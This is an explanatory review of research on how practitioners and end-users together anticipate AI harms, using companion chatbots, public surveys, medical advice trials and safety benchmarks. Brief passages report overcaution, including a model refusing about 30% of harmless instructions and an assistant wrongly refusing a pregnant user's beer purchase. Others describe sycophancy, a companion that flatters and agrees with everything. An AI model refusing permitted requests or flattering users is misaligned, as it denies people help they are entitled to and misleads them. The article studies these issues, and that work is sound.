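# Anticipating AI harms with practitioners and end-users together

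## What it means to anticipate AI harms together

Anticipating AI harms means working out, before a system reaches the public, how it could go wrong and whom it could hurt. Usually experts or the system's developers do this among themselves. Some teams also bring in people who will use the system to imagine possible failures together with the people building it.

In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) invented a companion chatbot called Salieri, which people would talk to for company and emotional support, and ran workshops in England on what it might do to them. They told participants to think like developers at the company behind Salieri and to name risks precisely enough for a colleague to act on. "Mental health" was too vague, but a chatbot that flatters its user and agrees with everything was specific enough, because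 a developer can make it less agreeable.

A lonely fifteen-year-old who already talks to an AI companion every night may fear quite different things. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier judged likely to come from 13- to 17-year-olds, though no one's age could be verified. One writer described a character as dead after an update changed its personality. Another had a panic attack on waking to find the site down. A third had relied on an app to manage their mental health and lost access to it because they were a minor. The age limit was presumably a safety measure. Interviewees in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) also said that safety filters had hurt them, and one complained of losing control over a product they paid for.

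In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% said they had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Those who had were lonelier on average, but the survey could not show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

### The terms

A *practitioner* is someone who designs, builds, tests, manages or reviews an AI system as part of their job, such as the engineer who tunes the companion's memory or the lawyer who reviews its age limit. An *end-user* uses the finished system directly, at work or in private life. An *affected non-user* lives with the system's consequences without using it. The standard example is a job applicant whom a hiring system scores, but companions also affect non-users. One of the Reddit writers felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt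 the chatbot. The person at school had a stake in this without ever opening the app.

A *harm* is a bad consequence for a person, a group or society. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) describes it as a setback to somebody's interests caused by the design, deployment or use of an AI system. A *failure mode* is a recurring way in which a system, its makers or its users go wrong, such as invented facts or use outside the intended setting. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of failure modes that covers design, development, release and use, so it includes careless decisions about training data as well as bad answers. Harm can also occur without any failure. For example, a teenager may give up sleep to talk to an AI companion that is working as intended, because it is warm, attentive and available at 2 a.m.

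*Risk* is a possible harm combined with its likelihood and severity. The US standards agency NIST and the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3* text, both define it in nearly those words. An outage of an AI companion is close to certain, but many users won't be much bothered by it. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) cites a far more severe harm, the suicides of two adolescents after prolonged conversations with companions, as linked to the technology's risks.

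A *mitigation* is a change to a system, its rules or its surroundings made to prevent or reduce a harm. An *impact assessment* is a systematic review in which a team identifies and documents a system's possible benefits, risks and mitigations. The *context of use* is the setting, purpose and conditions in which people use a system, including ones its makers never intended. For example, some of the attachments on Reddit were to ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant.

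### Why harms are hard to see in time

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asked researchers to add a statement to their papers on possible misuse and the consequences of failure. For *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) read 35 of the accepted papers to see how researchers had responded. Some described harm only as war or mass disaster, or as anything that might slow the technology's adoption. Others left responsibility to engineers at later stages of development, or treated theoretical work as exempt. One team acknowledged that its method might fail in extreme circumstances but then ruled out any ethical or social consequences. Some statements were better, including one that raised concerns about the people who earn money labelling data by hand.

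Boyarskaya and colleagues attributed unanticipated AI harms to *failures of imagination*, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's term for pictures of the future too poor to include what actually happens. They argued that harm depends not only on the algorithm but also on who encounters the system, how much control that person has over it, and where it ends up. For example, developers first built general-purpose sentiment classifiers to assess product reviews, and other people later used them to predict suicidal intent. A standard checklist does little to anticipate such uses because it has to be general enough to fit every product. The people at risk may not even be users, like the academic whom students rate on a website. The proposed remedy therefore included consulting people the work might affect, as well as specialists such as social workers.

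This evidence is weak. Boyarskaya and colleagues quote examples but don't count how often each theme appeared, all the statements came from researchers, and they present their diagnosis as a conjecture. Some researchers may also have foreseen harms but left them out because they wanted people to admire their paper. Boyarskaya and colleagues did notice that some statements read like a sales pitch. To the extent that this motive was the problem, involving users would help more by making it awkward for researchers to omit harms than by suggesting harms they had missed.

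Some harms go unnoticed at first because they build up slowly. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports on a twelve-month study of RadPlan, an AI system used in a hospital, which included five workshops with radiation oncologists, physicists, dosimetrists and administrators. In the second month, a few of them mentioned that shortcuts were starting to appear, though the overall measures of success looked good. Loss of skill and worries about professional identity emerged only later. These were experienced users working with the real system, which is reason to expect less from a two-hour session before release.

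AI systems become harder to change as they develop. Boyarskaya and colleagues quote David Collingridge's statement of the dilemma: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) explain why. They collected 774 cases of AI use, 261 of them cases of harm, and looked for gaps between the performance a task requires and the performance a model can realistically reach. Moderate accuracy is enough for a voicemail transcript but not for a court record. If the gap lies in the idea itself, later repairs cannot close it, and attempts to correct a biased dataset can even make the bias worse. Errors in early systems for predicting child maltreatment were so harmful that critics pushed developers to build lower-risk, preventive tools instead. Saxena and colleagues had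 feedback from about 20 academics, five data scientists and three designers, but do not report consulting end-users.

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) add in *ECHO* that a team's room for fundamental change shrinks as it commits resources. With companions, late changes can also hurt users who have become attached to a personality. While Salieri is still a sketch, its makers can decide, without harming any users, that it will never act hurt when someone logs off. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and took the older GPT-4o out of the standard menu. The backlash, partly from users attached to GPT-4o's personality, was strong enough that the company restored the model for paying customers.

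Early foresight can still be useful, as long as people don't mistake it for prediction. Tantalaki and colleagues borrow the idea of *anticipatory governance* from the social study of science. It means exploring plausible consequences while there is still time to act on them, without claiming to know which will happen.

### Who is in the room

Studies differ in whom they ask, and readers can easily mistake a finding about only practitioners or only end-users for a finding about both. The studies use four basic arrangements of participants.

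Most software for anticipating AI harms assumes that practitioners work alone. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several such tools, including AHA!, which uses language models to write examples of harm for different kinds of people, and Farsight, which shows developers reports of past incidents that resemble the application they are building. Govers and colleagues reviewed eight AI tools for impact assessment and found that all of them served individual practitioners and neglected how teams work together. Their own workshops also centred on the practitioner's role, since the organisers told the participants, who were company employees, researchers and students, to act as developers. No actual product team took part.

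Users can also meet without practitioners. The hospital workshops on RadPlan are an example, and so are the Global AI Dialogues, in which researchers gathered laypeople's views on generative AI in Nigeria, Germany and Japan.

Alternatively, a researcher can consult the two groups separately and compare or combine their answers. Li and colleagues asked eight responsible-AI experts to confirm which AI failure each scenario illustrated, then surveyed 960 members of the US public about the scenarios. The experts' role was narrow, since they checked the questions but did not answer them. Separate consultation can also miss the people most directly involved. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, researchers interviewed eight parents and 13 developmental psychologists in the main study and showed them real conversations between young people and AI companions. The interviewees did not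 include young people or developers.

In a *joint session*, practitioners and end-users imagine failures and harms in the same meeting. Unlike in separate sessions, they can answer each other. For example, a teenager says that an update felt like a death, an engineer replies that the old model could stay available for three months, and the teenager can say whether that would make any difference. A researcher carrying notes between two groups would probably report the complaint and the proposal, but not the teenager's response to the proposal.

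Practitioners and end-users can overlap. NIST's *Appendix A* describes end-users as ranging from AI experts to people using the technology for the first time, and many developers use chatbots. The capacity in which people take part usually determines their group, but not how much they know. An engineer who talks to an AI companion after work is a real user of it, but their experience differs from that of a fifteen-year-old, or of someone who doesn't know why its personality changed overnight.

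### Where the practice comes from

The oldest root is *participatory design*, which *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (2019) traces to a 1970s political movement that wanted workers and management to decide together what technology came into the workplace. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) call its characteristic device a hybrid space, a workshop that belongs to neither designers nor users, where both learn from each other through stories, role-play and rough prototypes. Joint sessions descend from that workshop. *Value-sensitive design* added a concern for the moral values of indirect stakeholders, people whom a technology affects although they never use it. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) calls this approach valuable but reports other scholars' complaint that it expands participation to an unmanageable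 size. It would be hard, for example, to list everyone a companion chatbot might affect.

*Strategic foresight* developed separately as a structured way for governments and companies to think about possible futures, and planners can do it on their own. Govers and colleagues took their workshop exercises from this tradition, starting with 30 methods from collections such as those of the United Nations and the UK government. Joint sessions put foresight's questions about the future to the mixed groups used in participatory design. Involving such groups has become a common aspiration in AI. NIST lists end users and potentially impacted people among those who can supply context about a system's effects, and Delgado and colleagues gathered 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory. Most of those projects consulted people on particular settings but left the main decisions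 to the designers, a practice that has been widely criticized.

### Two reasons for inviting users

People favour participation for different reasons. Delgado and colleagues separate an instrumental motive, that participation leads to better outcomes, from a normative one, that including the people a technology may affect is right in itself. Applied to harms, the first becomes a *knowledge reason*, that users notice things practitioners miss, so a list they make together will be fuller or more accurate. The second becomes a *rights reason*, that people who will bear the consequences should have a say in what gets built. Both reasons came up at a June 2024 workshop, whose proceedings the National Academies published as *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). Tawanna Dillahunt of the University of Michigan said that a team is much more likely to anticipate harms in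 time to address them if it involves community members early. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic spoke of moving decisions about AI beyond a few highly capitalised private companies.

Speakers often give both reasons together, but different evidence bears on each. The knowledge reason is an empirical claim, so an experiment can test it. Some teams could list Salieri's harms with teenage users present, and others without them. If the lists were alike, or if a language model playing a teenager supplied the same harms at a fraction of the cost, the knowledge reason for inviting actual teenagers would be much weaker. The rights reason would be unaffected, because correctly guessing what people would have said doesn't fulfill a duty to hear them.

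Suppose instead that the teenagers come up with a dozen harms that no engineer had thought of, and the company writes them all down but makes the same decisions about memory, updates and age limits as it would have made anyway. The session served the knowledge reason for involving them, at least as far as the list goes, but it did very little for the rights reason, which depends on whether anyone in the room could get a decision changed. That test applies at least as strongly to affected non-users, who never chose the product and cannot protect themselves by deleting it.

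## What practitioners and end-users each notice and miss

Inviting users adds knowledge only if they notice things that practitioners miss. But the two groups can have different concerns without either knowing more. Suppose Salieri's engineers worry that stored conversations will leak, while its users worry that the character will forget them. The engineers may know how long the company keeps conversations, which users can't see, and the users may have had a companion that lost its memory, which the engineers know about only from complaints. Once everyone understands both problems, they may still disagree about which is worse. Pooling knowledge and experience can lengthen the list of harms. A disagreement over values doesn't add to the list, but it may change which harm the company fixes first, or whether it builds Salieri at all.

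### What users notice

Li and colleagues asked 960 US participants to imagine Waso, a made-up chatbot that produces text and images. They wrote 24 scenarios, many based on real incidents, to illustrate 12 failure modes. In one, you ask Waso for nut-free recipes to cook for a friend with a nut allergy, and it suggests one that includes a cereal containing nuts. About half the participants read only how someone was using the chatbot and had to say what could go wrong. The rest also read what did go wrong. Everyone then described a possible consequence. Each participant saw one version of one scenario, so only about 20 people responded to each version of a scenario.

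The problems people mentioned were mostly bad answers. Hallucination, in which a system states invented facts as true, came up in 15.3% of participants' explanations of their views on AI's capabilities and in 26.7% of their answers about what could go wrong in a scenario. Other poor output, such as wordy or nonsensical answers, came up in 10.5% and 27.8%, respectively. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use, the way developers collect and use data, companies' silence about what a system can't do, or uses that developers had not anticipated. More than half of the explanations about capabilities (54.8%) were entirely positive. One person wrote, "I feel like AI is non biased and fact based."

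Experience with a product doesn't always make people wary of it. Another participant, listing the benefits of AI, wrote that it had cured psychological problems caused by their parents and helped them choose nutritional supplements, and that they sometimes used chatbots as companions. Li and colleagues saw this use of AI as itself reflecting a failure mode. In a session about Salieri, that person could describe in detail what it is like to rely on an AI companion, but might never call it a risk.

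### Why data and release decisions go unmentioned

Li and colleagues think that people notice the failures they run into. A user can check whether a court case is invented by looking it up, but can't tell from a chatbot's answer whose writing the developers used to train it, or whether those writers agreed. Release decisions are just as hard to see. If a company markets a chatbot as a robot lawyer without saying how often it gets the law wrong, the customer sees only a confident letter contesting a parking ticket. This explanation fits an earlier analysis of reported incidents, in which failures of development and evaluation, a category that includes hallucination, affected end-users more often than other failures did.

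Participants knew that AI makers' choices mattered. When Li and colleagues asked who should deal with the harms, 46.7% named AI companies and 48.9% named governments or regulators. Participants could hold a company responsible without being able to say which of its decisions had caused the harms.

Participants who used no AI tools brought up data collection more often than users did, and one of them said generative AI rests on "the theft of intellectual properties." Li and colleagues suggest that this objection may be why some of them avoid AI tools. If so, a company that recruits participants only from its own customers will miss some of the people most likely to raise the objection.

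Users could often think through a data problem once someone had pointed it out. In one scenario, you ask Waso to help plan a long weekend. Of the 20 or so people who read only that, 18 described lost time or a useless answer. The other version added that Waso replied, correctly, that you hadn't been on a trip for months, although you hadn't recently told it that. Seven people in that group wrote about not being told about or able to control how a company uses their data, and lost time was no longer a common answer. In all five scenarios about data, the common risks, meaning those named by at least a fifth of participants, were entirely different in the two versions. In most of the other scenarios, the two versions shared at least one common risk.

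The groups are very small, and Li and colleagues stress the opposite, that people usually named similar risks whether or not they had read about the failure. But the data scenarios are the ones where a practitioner would have something to add. An engineer can tell Salieri's users what data the company stores and for how long, the users can say what it would mean to them if their parents or an employer read it, and neither could easily supply the other's information.

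The survey shows what participants thought to mention, so it shouldn't be read as a test of what they knew. Participants were asked only for "something" that could go wrong, and a person who wrote about invented facts may also have known all about scraped training data. Most scenarios also cast the participant as the user, which, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, may have kept people from thinking of users as the ones who do harm. Few participants mentioned people misusing chatbots, but they plainly knew it happens, because when they read about failures caused by users, they found them more believable than other kinds. Everyone who read about students handing in AI-written essays rated it very likely, while only one person said the same of a chatbot that answers a student with gibberish.

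The participants were also unusually familiar with AI. 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a Pew Research Center survey published two months earlier. Among those who used AI tools, 57.4% called themselves proficient, and 29.2% had a degree or work experience in computing, so some of them could have taken part in a joint session as either practitioners or end-users. People with less experience of AI might miss more, or might be quicker to say they don't trust it.

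The survey has no matching figure for practitioners because its eight experts, seven of them graduate students, only checked the scenarios. Four experts saw each of the 24 scenarios, and in three scenarios at least two experts did not accept the researchers' explanation. One expert wrote that with a general-purpose chatbot it was hard to say when a use counted as unanticipated. If people trained in the subject can't agree on what has failed, a user who describes a problem without the right label may still understand it.

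### The same failure in different settings

Users contributed more about consequences. Li and colleagues wrote two scenarios about failures of commonsense reasoning. One was the nut-free recipe, and in the other, you are writing a trivia quiz and Waso tells you that no African country begins with the letter K. An engineer might classify both as the same kind of failure and look for a common cause. Participants identified wasted time and false beliefs as harms in the quiz scenario, and bodily injury as a harm in the recipe scenario. Before seeing any scenario, they had mostly talked about large social problems such as job losses, which came up in 12.8% of their explanations of AI's impact. Given a concrete situation, they also thought of lawsuits, lost earnings, trouble at work and physical injury.

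They also knew something about how people adapt. One participant who read the allergy scenario said they had asked AI for recipes before but wouldn't do so here, because "It could be life and death." A developer estimating how often a wrong recipe will hurt someone needs to know whether cooks behave like that. Participants overall rated physical harms as less likely than other kinds, perhaps partly because of such caution. The scenario can't show whether people actually avoid using a chatbot when a guest has an allergy, but practitioners in a session with actual users could at least ask when they last did so.

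The Salieri workshops required harms to be specific enough for a developer to act on, and a failure mode alone is too general. For example, "the companion invents facts" could mean that it misremembers a user's favourite band or that it makes up a safe dose of a medicine. A user who asks it about medicines is likely to know which matters.

### Lay people's harms beside an expert list

For *Particip-AI* (2024), Mun, Jiang and colleagues asked 295 people in the United States to imagine uses for AI and then the harms one of those uses could cause. The researchers recruited for a mix of ages and ethnic groups, and no experts took part. Participants read about Tech-X, which resembled the chatbots of the time, and Tech-X 10, a version five to ten years away that had expert-level knowledge and could connect to the internet and other devices. Much of the Tech-X 10 description already fits systems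 that people use in 2026. Each participant picked the task they thought AI would change most and wrote about how misuse and poor performance could cause harm.

Asking about both misuse and poor performance brought out different worries from the same people. For misuse, social and psychological effects came up most often, in 35.3% of answers. These included manipulation (12.9%), misinformation (12.5%) and harm to mental health (12.2%). For poor performance, people focused more on economic effects, which appeared in 33.6% of answers, and physical ones, which appeared in 29.8%.

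Mun and colleagues then compared these themes with harms that experts had already identified, particularly those in a 2023 assessment by Solaiman and others. The lay participants added distrust in AI, distrust in institutions and stalled progress. For example, one expected people to trust medical professionals less. The experts covered environmental harm and the labour of the people who prepare training data, both of which participants seldom mentioned. Mun and colleagues concluded that the two approaches complement each other.

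That is the most direct support here for the idea that the two groups' knowledge is complementary, but it rests on few answers. Distrust in institutions appeared in 5.8% of the answers about misuse, or about 17 people. Stalled progress appeared in 2%, or about six people, though they rated the severity of their harms at an average of 7.5 on an eight-point scale. A harm only has to come up once to get on the list, so low percentages matter more in a small meeting than in a large survey. If eight people like these each wrote down their worries alone, the chance that at least one would mention distrust in institutions is about 38% (1 − 0.942⁸). For environmental harm, which appeared in 1.4% of answers, it is about 11%. Talking together could raise or lower those odds.

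The comparison was also uneven. The experts had produced a general assessment of AI systems, while the participants each considered one use and spent about 25 minutes on the whole survey. Mun and colleagues compared the participants' themes with the experts' published work but didn't give experts the same questions. They also had GPT-4 sort about three-quarters of the answers into categories that the researchers had developed by hand. For harms, GPT-4's sorting agreed substantially with the researchers' own, which is good enough for the big themes but less so for a theme that only a handful of people raised.

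The harms that lay people leave out may also change quickly. When Li and colleagues asked about AI's overall impact in August 2025, 11.6% of the explanations mentioned environmental damage. Mun and colleagues had asked about the harms of one particular use, so the two figures don't measure a trend. Li and colleagues suspect that media coverage had made people more aware of the issue, since earlier research had not found it to be a major public concern. A team that relies on a two-year-old account of what the public overlooks could wrongly assume that people don't know about data centres' water use.

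Participants also described what they would lose if nobody built the system. About a third (32.9%) described limits on human potential, such as time wasted on tedious tasks, and 26.1% described lost information or resources. One thought people would miss a chance to deal with their loneliness. Ratings of the harm of not building the application were a better predictor of whether participants thought it should exist than ratings of the harms of building it. In a model with all ratings on a common scale, the harm of not building had a coefficient of 0.27, compared with −0.08 for harm from misuse and −0.12 for harm from poor performance, neither of which was statistically distinguishable from zero.

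Safety teams need to know what users get from an AI companion, because a mitigation can take it away, as an age limit did for the teenager on Reddit. Practitioners who set such a limit know what they hope to prevent, but they may have little idea what the user will lose.

### What practitioners overlook

Many people, including designers, writers and lawyers as well as engineers, now build AI applications by writing instructions, or prompts, for a large language model. For *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten such practitioners at Google, each of whom brought a prompt they had recently written. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI said they typically considered harms while writing prompts, but none of the six without it said so.

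The ten then rated ideas for a tool. Being able to add and edit possible uses of their application averaged 4.2, and having an AI model suggest uses averaged 4.1. AI-suggested harms averaged 3.8 and news of related incidents 3.3. With ten people, the individual gaps mean little, but the order makes sense. A prompt for a translator contains instructions about translation, so someone writing it might not consider that people could rely on the translator at a hospital. Without thinking of that use, it is hard to think of the patients it could affect.

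Wang and colleagues built Farsight to fill that gap. While a practitioner writes a prompt, it shows a warning symbol, reports of past incidents, and possible uses and harms written by a language model. The practitioner can also open a larger diagram of uses, the people each use affects, and the harms to them, and can edit any part of it. In an evaluation with 42 practitioners, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using the tool. Their comments suggested that it had shifted their attention from the model to end-users, people affected indirectly, and harms that lead to further harms.

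This complicates the argument that end-users should be included for what they know. The practitioners improved with no user in the room, so they were already capable of noticing some of what they had overlooked but hadn't been thinking about it. If a warning symbol and a diagram can get an engineer to consider end-users, a company may reasonably ask why it should pay to involve them.

Wang and colleagues studied only practitioners, so their results don't show whether the additional harms practitioners identified were ones that users would have named. In one of their examples, a practitioner writes a prompt for a therapy chatbot. With a little help, that person could probably think of a suicidal user who gets bad advice, but it is less clear that they would think of a user who panics because the site is down. That harm became public on Reddit only after a user had a panic attack and wrote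 about it.

Expertise in responsible AI seems to matter at least as much as job title. Four engineers who never think about harms while they work will contribute differently from a group that includes a specialist who does so every day, even if both groups work with the same users. If an experiment found that adding users to the engineers' group produced a longer list of harms, that would not show that the specialist's group needed users as much.

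### Experts and the public rating the same futures

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues made a larger comparison in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025; first version 2024). They surveyed 119 academic AI experts, 77 of them in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public. Each participant saw 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "teaches students" or "divides society." They rated how likely each was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it would be and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

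On average, experts considered the statements more likely than the public did (25.2 against 12.7), less risky (19.3 against 34.7) and more useful (15.3 against −5.2). Both groups judged the statements negatively overall, but experts less so (−4.0 against −19.7). The overall difference was statistically significant but small. The groups largely agreed on which statements were better or worse, with a correlation of 0.86 between their overall judgements.

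The averages suggest that experts simply worry less, but some of the individual statements reversed the pattern.

| Within ten years, AI… | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Risk, experts | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prefers certain groups of people | 66.7 | 13.0 | 62.3 | 38.2 |
| independently writes news | 81.0 | 55.5 | 70.2 | 50.3 |
| supervises our behavior in public | 70.8 | 55.2 | 61.5 | 45.8 |
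| is misused by criminals | 90.5 | 67.7 | 77.8 | 68.4 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −21.6 | 25.9 | 17.6 | 39.8 |
| decides on medical treatments | 47.4 | 29.7 | 12.8 | 45.9 |
| flies and lands airplanes by itself | 44.9 | 25.2 | −13.0 | 37.0 |

Experts saw more risk than the public did in discrimination, automated news, surveillance and crime. One person using a chatbot would have trouble noticing that it treats another group worse, because that takes the kind of comparison across many users that researchers make professionally. The public saw more risk in loneliness, medical decisions and flying, where they can easily picture themselves as the lonely person, the patient or the passenger. This fits Li and colleagues' findings on visible and invisible failures, although Brauner and colleagues did not ask people for their reasons.

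Loneliness is the most telling example for a product like Salieri. The public thought AI would more likely than not lead to personal loneliness, while experts thought this unlikely. The ratings don't show who is right. A team of people like these experts might leave loneliness off its list of harms because it seemed improbable, and a few users could at least make them defend that decision.

Brauner and colleagues also looked at how people weigh risk against benefit, which comes closer to a difference in values. Whether experts seem to discount risk depends on the analysis. When the researchers used each person's average ratings of risk and benefit to predict that person's overall judgement, benefit counted about 3.2 times as much as risk among experts and about twice as much among the public, so experts appeared to give risk less weight. When they used the average ratings of each statement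 instead, risk had almost the same weight in both groups, with coefficients of −0.48 and −0.50, and experts differed mainly in giving more weight to benefits.

Even a real difference in weighting would be hard to attribute to expertise. Familiarity may make AI seem less dangerous, as Brauner and colleagues suggest, or people who already like AI may be more likely to study it. The groups also differed in age and sex, and the main comparisons did not adjust for either. The 119 experts included 93 men and had a median age of 36.5, while the public sample had slightly more women than men and a median age of 51. Many academics build AI systems, but this was not a sample of product teams.

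### Telling knowledge from values

A difference that comes from missing information should shrink when someone supplies the information. In the weekend-trip scenario, for example, participants started thinking about personal data when they read what the chatbot had said. A difference in values should remain after the explanation. Two of Mun and colleagues' participants considered AI that would help with buying groceries. They agreed on what the system would do, and both recognised that without it people would have to manage on their own. One wanted the application built, but the other didn't, because shopping makes people "go outside and interact in society."

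Both of those people were members of the public, so a company can't expect its users to share a single set of values that it can compare with its own. It also shouldn't assume that every user who objects misunderstands the technology. Someone who doesn't want an AI companion in a care home may know exactly how it works. In Brauner and colleagues' survey, experts and the public both thought AI conversation partners for elderly people were a good thing on average, but with an average of 18.1 among the public, many people may not have agreed.

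The studies also compare different things. Only Mun and colleagues compared harms that lay people thought of with harms that experts identified. Li and colleagues sorted the public's answers using a taxonomy of failures, Wang and colleagues compared practitioners' performance before and after they used a tool, and Brauner and colleagues compared attitudes to statements that the researchers had written. None of the four projects asked both a product team and its users what could go wrong with the same system. The users' column in the table below therefore has better support than the practitioners' column, which relies partly on what practitioners' jobs allow them to see.

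| Subject | Practitioners tend to supply | End-users tend to supply | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | What the company collects, keeps and trains on | What losing control of it would mean for them | Li and colleagues, public only; the practitioners' part is an inference |
| Wrong answers | The likely cause, and where else it may operate | Which errors they meet, and how they check or work around them | Li and colleagues, public only; the practitioners' part is an inference |
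| Context of use | The intended uses, and others if something prompts them to look | What is at stake in a particular setting | Wang and colleagues, practitioners only; Li and colleagues, public only |
| Bias, surveillance and crime | Greater concern about patterns across many people | Less concern on average, though still substantial | Brauner and colleagues, attitudes of academic experts and the public |
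| Loneliness and trust | Less expectation that AI will make people lonely | Concern about loneliness, manipulation and distrust in institutions | Brauner and colleagues, attitudes; Mun and colleagues, lay harms beside published expert work |
| Environment and data labour | Costs that arise away from the user | Few mentions in 2024, more about the environment in 2025 | Mun and colleagues; Li and colleagues, public only |
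| Restricting or not building the system | What a restriction would prevent | What they would lose, and what they would gladly do without | Mun and colleagues, public only; the practitioners' part is an inference |

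## Choosing participants for different users and contexts

Bean, Payne and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models that scored well on medical tests became less accurate when people consulted them. In *Beyond Templates*, De Miguel Velazquez (2025) cites this as a reason to study how people use AI as well as what a model can do by itself. She and her colleagues had earlier found that 69% of real-world AI harms arose in interactions between people and AI. She says fewer than 10% of safety evaluations in 2024 covered such harms.

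Inviting a single end-user to a session won't fix this, because users differ too much for one to represent the rest. Suppose Salieri tells two people that it will always be there for them. One uses it for fun on the train, and the other has stopped answering calls from friends. The second person has much more to lose by believing this promise.

### Why test scores don't carry over to users

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared language models working alone with people using the same models. The researchers gave 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from a standard test to two models, and to paid online participants who could chat with one of the models. A model's accuracy on a question only weakly predicted how often people answered it correctly with the model's help (the correlation was about 0.45). The researchers would have expected a correlation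 of about 0.9 if involving a person had made no difference.

GPT-4o alone beat the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points, but the gap fell below 10 when people used the models. People left things out or phrased questions ambiguously, which lowered accuracy. They also caught some of the models' mistakes, and the weaker model made more mistakes for them to catch. Both models are now old, but the problem persists with stronger ones. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices did far better with frontier models than without them, yet often scored below the models alone.

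In medicine, how people interpret advice matters as much as whether it is right. In a randomised trial, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*) showed 600 people in Germany who were not medical professionals a real patient's description of symptoms. Each person chose between emergency care, an ordinary doctor and treatment at home, then read advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again. Ada's advice raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%. Accuracy barely changed with ChatGPT, going from 54.8% to 54.2%.

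The ChatGPT group got worse at recognising problems that patients could treat at home, from 16.3% correct to 8.1%. Interviews with 24 other people suggest why. Some ignored advice that sounded generic. Others grew confused when ChatGPT contradicted them or listed frightening diagnoses first, and chose more urgent care to be safe. An unnecessary trip to a doctor might take up a retired person's afternoon but lose an hourly worker a day's pay, so even this fairly mild error would harm some people more than others.

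Participants in the trial read prepared answers about someone else's symptoms, so the trial did not test how well they could describe their own. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports on an experiment that simulated poor descriptions by giving ChatGPT incomplete ones. Expert and lay judges both accepted only 31% of its 94 answers. Researchers also know little about what people do after reading the advice. According to *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, studies of symptom-checking chatbots have mostly recorded intentions and opinions, not whether people went to a doctor.

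Users also have little influence over what counts as a good answer. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (2026) found that benchmark developers often wrote the scoring rules themselves, without drawing on users' experience, and scored a single reply instead of a conversation. Physicians sometimes judge the answers. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), they examined 888 answers to 222 patient questions and found 5% to 13% unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Physicians can recognise dangerous advice, but they may not know a patient's circumstances, such as whether the patient can afford a prescription.

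### The same answer, safe and unsafe

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters who reads an AI's reply. They collected replies from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money that anyone might ask. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation, chronic illness and poor technical skills. The most vulnerable clients had several such problems at once.

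Another model, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular client. The generic rating was about 5, or "safe." The same replies scored 5 to 6 for clients with low vulnerability, but about 3, or "somewhat unsafe," for highly vulnerable clients. The pattern was the same for all three models and for both health and money.

A vulnerable user could tell the chatbot about their situation, so the researchers added up to five personal facts to each question and collected new replies. The rating for highly vulnerable clients rose to almost 4, still about a point below the generic rating. Choosing different facts made no significant difference. On health topics, the five facts users said they were most likely to mention were almost the same as the five that professionals considered most relevant.

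Kempermann and colleagues did not check the model's ratings against human experts, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. They also relied on professionals to imagine the clients and a model to predict the consequences, rather than asking vulnerable people what they would have done with the advice. Someone actually in debt might know that they would never call the bank as suggested, or that calling made things worse last time.

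*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Yeonjun In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines a *user-specific unsafe response* as one that is safe for the general population but risky for a particular group. For example, a shopping agent that buys beer on request creates little risk for most adults, but more for someone who is pregnant or has alcohol use disorder. The researchers wrote 157 user profiles, covering medical conditions and criminal records, and matched them with 1,507 instructions that would be harmful to follow for those users. They gave 18 models both the profile and the instruction, and the models refused 18.6% of the time on average. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%, but it also refused about 30% of harmless instructions.

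Those models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The scoring is a more lasting problem because it counts only a refusal as safe. A pregnant woman may be buying beer for her guests, and an assistant that refuses because she is pregnant causes a different harm. Human annotators helped match profiles with instructions, but the test does not show what pregnant users would want the assistant to do. They might prefer a brief warning, or no mention of the pregnancy at all.

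### Characteristics that change the harm

*User characteristics* are traits that change what a system does to a person. Age, for example, can affect whether someone can avoid a failure. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures drawn mostly from the news. In one case, a security robot patrolling a shopping centre collided with a 16-month-old boy, who had less chance of stepping aside than an adult would have had.

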